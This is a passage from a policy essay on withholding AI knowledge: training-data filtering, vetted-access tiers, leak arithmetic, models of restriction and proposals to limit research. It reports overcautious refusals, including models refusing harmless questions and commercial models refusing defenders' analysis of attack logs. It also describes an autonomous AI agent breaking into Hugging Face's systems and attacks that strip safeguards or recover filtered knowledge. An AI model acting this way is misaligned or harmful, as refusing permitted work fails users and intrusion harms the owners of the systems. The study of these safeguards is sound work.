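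Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. That seems slightly too strong, because the estimate is based on the 10,000-step attack, after which the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one. But an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can easily run more, as O'Brien and colleagues accept. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, since the exam and document collection they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. This protection varies by subject, because most of the relevant protein data is public, whereas an attacker might need expert help to assemble a collection of truly dangerous instructions.

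Maiwald and colleagues found that their models became good at predicting a family of viral proteins only when trained on that family, and learned little about it from other families. This is one encouraging sign for data controls, because if a government restricted access to data on the most dangerous viruses, as some researchers have proposed, models could not easily make up for the gap.

Filtering works less well on behaviour than on facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that removing an entire field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic, or examples of a tendency such as toxic language, does not. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that an image model trained on no unsafe pictures still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time, and that further training on only safe pictures raised this to 25.3%.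 O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of ordinary data, while a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents.

Computer intrusion is the hardest case, because the same knowledge lets a programmer fix a flaw or exploit it. *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether filtering can separate the two uses. According to O'Brien, the Chinese company Moonshot has said it filtered the data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit hacking, but the results on its private tests look weak.

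Other developers have given few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Not all developers filter out weapons knowledge yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for particular harms to future versions.

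### Giving vetted users more

Filtering gives everybody the same reduced model, so a vaccine researcher loses access to the same knowledge as a terrorist. A developer could train a separate model for each kind of user, but that would be far too expensive for the largest models.

Roland and colleagues propose adding a removable module for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module always learns from the text, while the rest of the network learns from it only part of the time or not at all. The developer can then delete the module for ordinary users and keep it for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, even when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. However, they allowed the attacker only about half a million tokens, and they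 expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

EleutherAI suggests a cheaper arrangement for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give everyone the same filtered model and let trusted users search a library of the withheld documents. The model's ability to use text it is given would then be an advantage.

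In companies' current schemes, the model keeps its knowledge but refuses approved users less often. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and soon added further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now part of a wider programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's overview describes three levels for GPT-5.5, which the company has since superseded.

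| Access | Who can have it | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any user | Reviewing code for flaws and fixing them |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Confirming that a flaw is real, analysing malicious software |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Specialists who pass stronger checks | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw |

Individuals have to show government identification and use a physical security key to log in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Organisations apply separately and may have to describe their security expertise and planned work. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

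OpenAI can keep a record of what an approved member asks unless the member has separately negotiated "zero data retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI stores none of a customer's requests. OpenAI also says that no contract guarantees a customer access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. It does not appear to have published how many applicants it has refused, or who they were, so outsiders cannot tell how strict or fair the checks are.

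Less is public about how biologists get access. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. OpenAI would assess their purpose, laboratory safety and security, and then relax only the restrictions on biology.

### The comparison with reading licences

An Italian doctor who wanted a heretic's book had to persuade a church official that it was useful. People who apply to OpenAI for access have to make a similar case, and OpenAI considers, among other things, whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Both systems favour people with an institution behind them. A self-taught researcher may have an equally good reason for wanting access but fewer ways to prove it.

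The doctor had an easier argument, because Fuchs's botany had nothing to do with his religion. The code that proves a security flaw exists is often the code a criminal would use, so a security tester cannot separate the useful part from the dangerous part, and the decision depends much more on who is asking.

Checking thousands of people is also a burden. In 2012 the plan to share details of the bird flu experiments only with approved scientists collapsed, partly because nobody had a system for choosing them. OpenAI already has customer accounts, and software can check an identity document in minutes, but an identity check reveals little about what a person intends. With organisations, OpenAI leaves part of the vetting to the employer, which has to limit access to the right staff.

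In one respect, approved users pose a smaller risk of leaks than licensed readers did. A licensed reader had the whole book at home and could lend or copy it, whereas an OpenAI member receives only answers, and the company can withdraw access at once. OpenAI forbids members to share or resell their access, and wants organisations to keep approved work in a separate workspace, much as Cardinal Borromeo had to keep his forbidden books away from other readers.

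A security key can stop a thief who has stolen a password, but not a member who willingly passes on the answers. The resellers that allegedly served Chinese AI companies also show there is a market for other people's access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Some misuse may be tolerable for ordinary hacking, where defenders also gain from the scheme, but it would be much harder to accept for a weapon that one person could use to kill thousands.

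### Refusing people with good reasons

Safeguards also stop people who mean no harm. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, compared with about 6% for GPT-4. The questions were deliberately tricky, so the rates in everyday use would have been much lower.

Anthropic has measured its safeguards on real traffic. In January 2025 it reported that classifiers screening requests and answers for weapons information cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's refusals from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million. A version from January 2026 refused about 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million. That rate is very low, but dangerous requests are also rare. If ten of the million were dangerous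 and the classifiers caught them all, the other 490 refusals would be mistakes.

An average also doesn't show who gets refused. Someone asking for a recipe will probably never notice the classifiers, but a virologist or a security tester may run into them repeatedly. O'Brien reports that during AI safety research, the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable flagged attempts to make training runs more efficient. Even approved members of OpenAI's scheme can have a defensive request blocked, and OpenAI tells them how to report it.

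Filtering can also cause wrongful refusals. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with whole medical documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with only medical words filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase on other questions. The researchers think this second model had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would let it refuse a whole subject, but not distinguish safe questions within the subject from dangerous ones.

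### A toolkit for censors

The developers of Chinese models had to satisfy the state, so those models' refusals of political questions, which reached 60% for one model, are not mistakes of this kind. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that safety researchers are improving the methods behind such refusals. In their view, alignment, the work of making AI follow human intentions and values, can serve whoever chooses the values. The paper won an award at a leading machine-learning conference, according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026).

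They give examples from all three stages. Chinese companies reportedly filter training data using lists of politically sensitive keywords. The internet regulator reportedly expects each developer to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that its model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched a Chinese model called Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a separate filter had flagged it.

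Private owners can do something similar. After Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model, Grok, its tone quickly shifted towards his views. The shift apparently came from edits to the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and such edits take almost no effort. Some of the edits also led Grok to praise Hitler.

Ball and Hackemann count a use of alignment as abuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see what has happened. They don't treat every refusal as censorship, and withholding instructions for a weapon would not normally meet either criterion. They do not want alignment research to stop, but they recommend outside audits, tests that detect missing information without the developer's help, and enough competing models for users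 to have a choice.

Ball and Hackemann also discuss several objections. One is that a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, as China has done, although a ban is easier to notice than a missing fact. Another is that courts and laws prevent such abuse in democracies. This is more convincing for governments than for companies, since American law may protect a company's right to shape what its model says. Some libertarians take the opposite position and would abandon alignment altogether. They value tricks for getting around a model's refusals for the same reason that people under censorship value VPNs. Ball and Hackemann reply that models without safeguards would make it much easier for criminals and terrorists to do harm.

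Their examples show that censors use these methods, but not that safety research gave censors an ability they would otherwise have lacked. Keyword lists are much older than AI alignment, and companies would have developed training on human feedback anyway, because it makes models more useful.

Safeguards that are hard to remove are more worrying. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer political questions it had been refusing, and published the retrained model. This was possible because DeepSeek had left the knowledge in the weights. If researchers find a way to keep a subject out of an open-weight model permanently, a government could use it on the history of Tiananmen Square as well as on virology. A user could still paste in an article about Tiananmen and ask the model to explain it, but they would have to know already that there was something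 to look for.

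## Arguments and models that carry the history over to AI

History offers a precedent for almost any prediction about AI secrets. PGP reached Europe almost at once, while IBM kept its attack on ciphers secret for sixteen years. A past case supports an inference about AI only if the factors that decided its outcome also apply to AI. Vergennes's order of 1783, for example, worked because books were heavy, so its success is not evidence that a similar order would work on computer files.

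### Which cases people remember

The sample of known cases is also biased. A text that a censor suppressed perfectly leaves no copy and perhaps no mention, whereas people have retold the story of Galileo for centuries. Suppose that censors tried to destroy 100 texts and succeeded with 50, and that historians know about 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes. They would have 45 failures and five successes to study, and censorship would seem to fail nine times out of ten. (These numbers are invented.)

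Historians can partly correct for this bias where the censor kept a list of banned works. About 43% of the works on the Qianlong emperor's list have no surviving copy, though some of those would have disappeared anyway. The bias runs the other way for stolen secrets, because undetected thefts make secrecy look more effective than it was.

Matthijs Maas describes a similar bias in the history of technology in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and tend to forget the ones that nobody built. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas also says that the English neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Some of the other examples are doubtful. For instance, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars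 to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Maas also accepts that AI lacks several features that made past restraint easier, such as a long development period with nothing profitable to sell.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and calls secrecy a contested theme. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project is the most pessimistic about secrecy. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so developers should not put off safety research until just before they build powerful AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organization's deliberation and the trust countries need to cooperate.

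Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show what will not work or make an ambitious proposal thinkable. The technologies do need less in common for a warning to apply than for a policy to be copied. But there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can tell which of its outcomes were likely and which were luck.

### Opinions and means of harm

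Most of the evidence on censorship concerns opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes a common objection to banning them: a government that decides which arguments people may hear treats them like children, even if those arguments would lead to harm. This objection has little force against withholding a means of harm, because refusing to tell a murderer where the victim is hiding does not stop the murderer from hearing an argument.

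Many cases fall in between. Volokh (2004), in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, asks whether American law needs a new exception for speech that gives criminals useful information. According to CITP Blog's *Recommended Reading*, he would generally protect such speech, except when someone shares it with a few people who they know are likely to use it for a crime, or when the information could cause harm on the scale of a plague or a nuclear attack. In December 2025, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported a federal appeals ruling that the First Amendment does not protect a person who gives bomb-making information to someone they know intends a crime. A developer who publishes model weights doesn't know what any particular user intends, so the ruling probably doesn't cover open release.

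The distinction affects how well the historical evidence applies to AI. Italian doctors were slow to expurgate books because they thought the bans were foolish, whereas most American physicists kept quiet in 1940, as Szilard had wanted, because they feared a German bomb. The book bans may therefore understate how willing experts would be to keep a real weapon secret. But they also make partial compliance look more useful than it would be for a weapon, since a pope could tolerate a few disobedient readers. Model weights are hard to place on either side of the distinction, because the same file can be used to explain the history of Tiananmen Square and the weaknesses of a computer network.

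### Eight conditions

Suppression has tended to work under eight conditions, which the table applies to AI. The weights column covers unpublished models. A question mark means the evidence is thin or mixed.

| Condition | Model weights | Training methods | Hazardous know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model. | Partly. Small teams can find many methods, but testing them at full scale takes a large company. | No. Libraries, universities and websites already hold much of it. |
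| One jurisdiction without havens | No. Chinese developers train and publish strong models of their own. | No. Researchers in several countries develop and publish methods. | No. Scientists publish all over the world. |
| Costly copying | No (?). A thief can copy a terabyte in hours, unless the developer limits outgoing data. | No. An employee can explain some methods in a conversation. | No. A model can repeat instructions to any number of users. |
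| Low demand or good substitutes | Partly (?). Most users are content with a hosted or open model, but rivals and states may want the best weights. | No. Every competitor wants a better way to train. | Partly (?). Very few people want to build a weapon, but those few may accept no substitute. |
| Insiders willing to comply | Partly (?). Most staff protect their employer's models, but people with legitimate access seem to have caused the best-known leaks. | Partly (?). Companies profit from keeping methods secret, but researchers take them to new jobs. | Partly (?). Many scientists accept limits on dangerous work, but the bird flu teams wanted to publish. |
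| Need for skill or materials | Partly. Running thousands of copies takes many chips, but a $6,000 computer can run one slowly. | Yes. A thief also needs chips, data and engineers. | Partly (?). A biological weapon takes materials and laboratory skill, but a computer attack may take little more than a computer. |
| Slow rediscovery | No. Rivals can match a model's abilities within months without its weights. | No (?). Rivals matched OpenAI's reasoning method in four months, but outsiders cannot count the methods that are still secret. | No (?). Two companies separately found cryptographic weaknesses within months, but discoveries in biology may take longer. |
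| Tolerance of leaks | Partly (?). A company can survive the theft of an ordinary model, but one theft of a very dangerous model could be too many. | Yes (?). A leak shortens a company's lead, and the thief still needs time to use the method. | No. One capable and malicious reader may be enough. |

Adding up the answers would be misleading, because one strong condition can make up for several missing ones. Nuclear design ideas leaked, for example, but the difficulty of making fissile material still held most countries back. The closest equivalent in AI is the need for chips to train a model, which makes stolen methods less useful to anyone without chips. Hazardous knowledge about computer attacks has no such protection, so withholding it can probably achieve only delay.

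Protection of training methods also has the most room to improve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that companies increasingly leave their methods unpublished for commercial reasons, but suggests that they neglect the security of methods more than the security of weights. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say the technology for protecting methods or weights needs significant further work. They think restricted access is ready to use, but that models nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes do not exist even as working prototypes.

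### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose ten companies hold the same secret, and each has a 2% chance of losing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep it for five years, or 50 company-years, is 0.98 to the 50th power, about 36%. Nobody knows the true yearly risk, and 2% is only an example, but small risks add up quickly across companies and years. To give the secret a 90% chance of lasting five years, each company would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.2%.

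Reducing the number of holders helps about as much as improving their security.

| Holders | Yearly risk for each | Chance of no leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 36% |
| 10 | 1% | 61% |
| 5 | 2% | 60% |
| 3 | 2% | 74% |
| 1 | 2% | 90% |

The answer also changes if the risks are linked. If the only danger is a break-in at a cloud provider that all ten companies use, again with a 2% chance each year, the secret's chance of surviving rises to 90%, because either all the companies lose it or none does. But a shared provider would probably add a new danger without removing the old ones. If its 2% yearly risk is added to the separate risks, the chance of survival falls from 36% to 33%.

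Uncertainty about the risk also links the companies' outcomes. If the yearly risk is the same for every company and equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the secret has a 61% chance of lasting five years in the first case and a 22% chance in the second, which averages to about 41%. That is higher than the 36% for a certain 2% risk, but anyone who plans for 41% will be either far too pessimistic or far too optimistic.

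Training methods leak through people, so it makes more sense to count the people who know a method than the companies that do. If 1,000 researchers know a method and each has a 0.1% chance per year of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret for even one year is about 37%.

Rediscovery limits how long security can keep a secret. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance each year of discovering the secret independently. Even with perfect security, the secret would last five years only about 33% of the time, and with the original ten companies only about 12%. A company that expects early rediscovery should therefore spend less on keeping the secret forever and more on using the delay.

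### Whom does withholding delay?

A delay is useful only if it slows attackers more than defenders. Commey (2026) examines this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* by modelling a laboratory that has built an AI system useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can restrict access to the system, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any.

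Three groups use the system. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organized criminals, can steal it or find a substitute. Opportunistic adversaries misuse it only if it is easy to get. Defenders are a large, scattered group that includes hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software.

If the laboratory withholds the weights, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders each look for a good enough substitute. Commey assumes that each group has a constant rate of finding one, written λ, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. Access now counts for more than access later, and the discount rate ρ sets how much more. A group's expected access under restriction, added up over time, is then

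access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ)).

Immediate release would give the group 1/ρ, so restriction leaves it with a fraction λ / (λ + ρ) of that. In Commey's main example, ρ is 0.35. The adversaries' rate is 0.95, an average wait of just over a year, and the defenders' rate is 0.70, an average of about 17 months. The adversaries keep 0.95/1.30, or 73%, of the access that release would have given them, and the defenders keep 0.70/1.05, or 67%. Restriction therefore delays the defenders more. In general, it gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

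This does not make release the better policy, because opportunistic adversaries have almost no other route to the system and so gain the most from its publication. Commey also counts the general benefits of access and a one-off penalty because nobody can recall published weights. In the main example, the best policy is to give selected defenders the system 1.72 years before publishing it. Publication with safeguards comes a close second, well ahead of permanent restriction. The 1.72-year figure is not advice, because Commey capped the head start at two years.

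A head start helps only if the defenders finish their work before the adversaries find a substitute. The chance of this is about 72% at the rates in the main example. With slow defenders and fast adversaries, it can be as low as 11% with a full year's head start.

All of these figures depend on inputs that Commey chose for illustration. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publication with safeguards was best in 44%, the head start in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and publication with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities. With a wider range of inputs, permanent restriction was best in 32% of combinations, and with a narrower range it was best in only 8%. The harm from a catastrophe is also an input, so somebody who thinks a published model could kill millions can enter a larger number and get a different answer.

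The assumption that the two groups find substitutes independently is particularly doubtful. If the most likely substitute is an open-weight model from a Chinese competitor, attackers and defenders will be able to download it on the same day. The outcome then depends on who can use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which a state can easily supply but a small hospital cannot. In the main example, Commey tested delays between getting the weights and using them, and found that immediate release with safeguards did better than the head start only if defenders could use the weights sooner than adversaries.

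Commey's best real example of restriction hurting defenders is a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had entered some of its systems. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its own internal research models. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Restriction clearly hindered a defender here, though one case is little evidence of how often this happens. Emergency access for vetted defenders might also have solved the problem without anyone publishing anything.

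### The case that restriction backfires

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open weights may make the world less safe. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes from the perspective of countries that cannot train leading models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. If the rest cannot download good models, Gomes expects them to depend on foreign services, use AI through informal channels or turn to suppliers that Western regulators cannot supervise. This would be displacement, and it would also leave the authorities less able to see how AI was being used.

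Gomes compares model weights to encryption software, which people copied across borders despite American export law, and contrasts both with the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Gomes therefore recommends building controls into AI chips so that an international body could check how people use the chips, wherever the weights go.

There is evidence of displacement, but it doesn't show that displacement cancels out the benefits of restriction. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. But those were public tools that employers had banned, so their use is weak evidence of where a would-be attacker would go if nobody published dangerous weights. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. This example also counts against governing AI through chips, which Gomes favors, though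 Gomes accepts that smuggling would remain a problem. The historical evidence is mixed too, because the Paris Index of 1544 does not seem to have driven much printing to provincial towns.

The best reply to Gomes is that a partial restriction can be worth having when the harm is irreversible. Gomes largely concedes this, accepting that limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. The narrower claim that displacement may offset the gains unless governments also provide a supervised alternative is much easier to defend than the paper's title.

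### The case for limits on research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose far more restriction than exists now. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

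They would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They argue that better methods weaken any limit on chips. If the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year, as they assume, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s need two years for the larger run and about a week for the smaller one, so a small company could then carry out a banned project unnoticed.

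Scher and colleagues expect the ban to work mainly because "most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also point to precedents for cooperation. In 1975 biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, and from 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

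The historical evidence mostly supports Scher and colleagues on compliance. Venetian printers and Qing publishers avoided far more than the authorities had banned, and few were willing to defy them. If 99% of the 5,000 obeyed, the remaining 50 would find it hard to get chips, money or colleagues. But a few people with ordinary hardware might still find a much cheaper way to build AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that such small efforts would be hard to detect.

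A researcher's respect for the law also helps only if the law forbids the work. Soviet physicists who built the bomb were obeying their government. A state that joined the agreement and secretly broke it might be able to rely on its most law-abiding scientists. The draft tries to address this with interviews by foreign officials, asylum for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

The same caution among Venetian and Qing publishers is a reason to doubt that a ban could be narrow. In the model of Italian scholarship, a censorship rate of only 18% did great damage over several generations. AI safety researchers use many of the same methods as researchers who make AI more capable, so they would have reason to worry about whether a ban covered their work. Scher and colleagues propose an office to answer such questions, which would help if it answered quickly.

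Governments could also abuse these powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions bans on sedition that officials used against legitimate war protest, and they could just as easily turn an agency that tracks researchers against critics. Gomes raises a similar worry about chip controls and would require several parties to approve any shutdown. Scher and colleagues accept the danger but reply that the current race could leave ten people or fewer in control of the most powerful technology in history. Their reply is strong only if superintelligence is close.

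Supporters of the agreement can answer Gomes that a ban covering the United States, China and most other countries would leave dangerous work few places to move. They can also say that controls in new chips would not suffice if better methods made old chips good enough. Gomes's best answer is that no such agreement exists, so for now a government can restrict only its own people. Scher and colleagues themselves estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.
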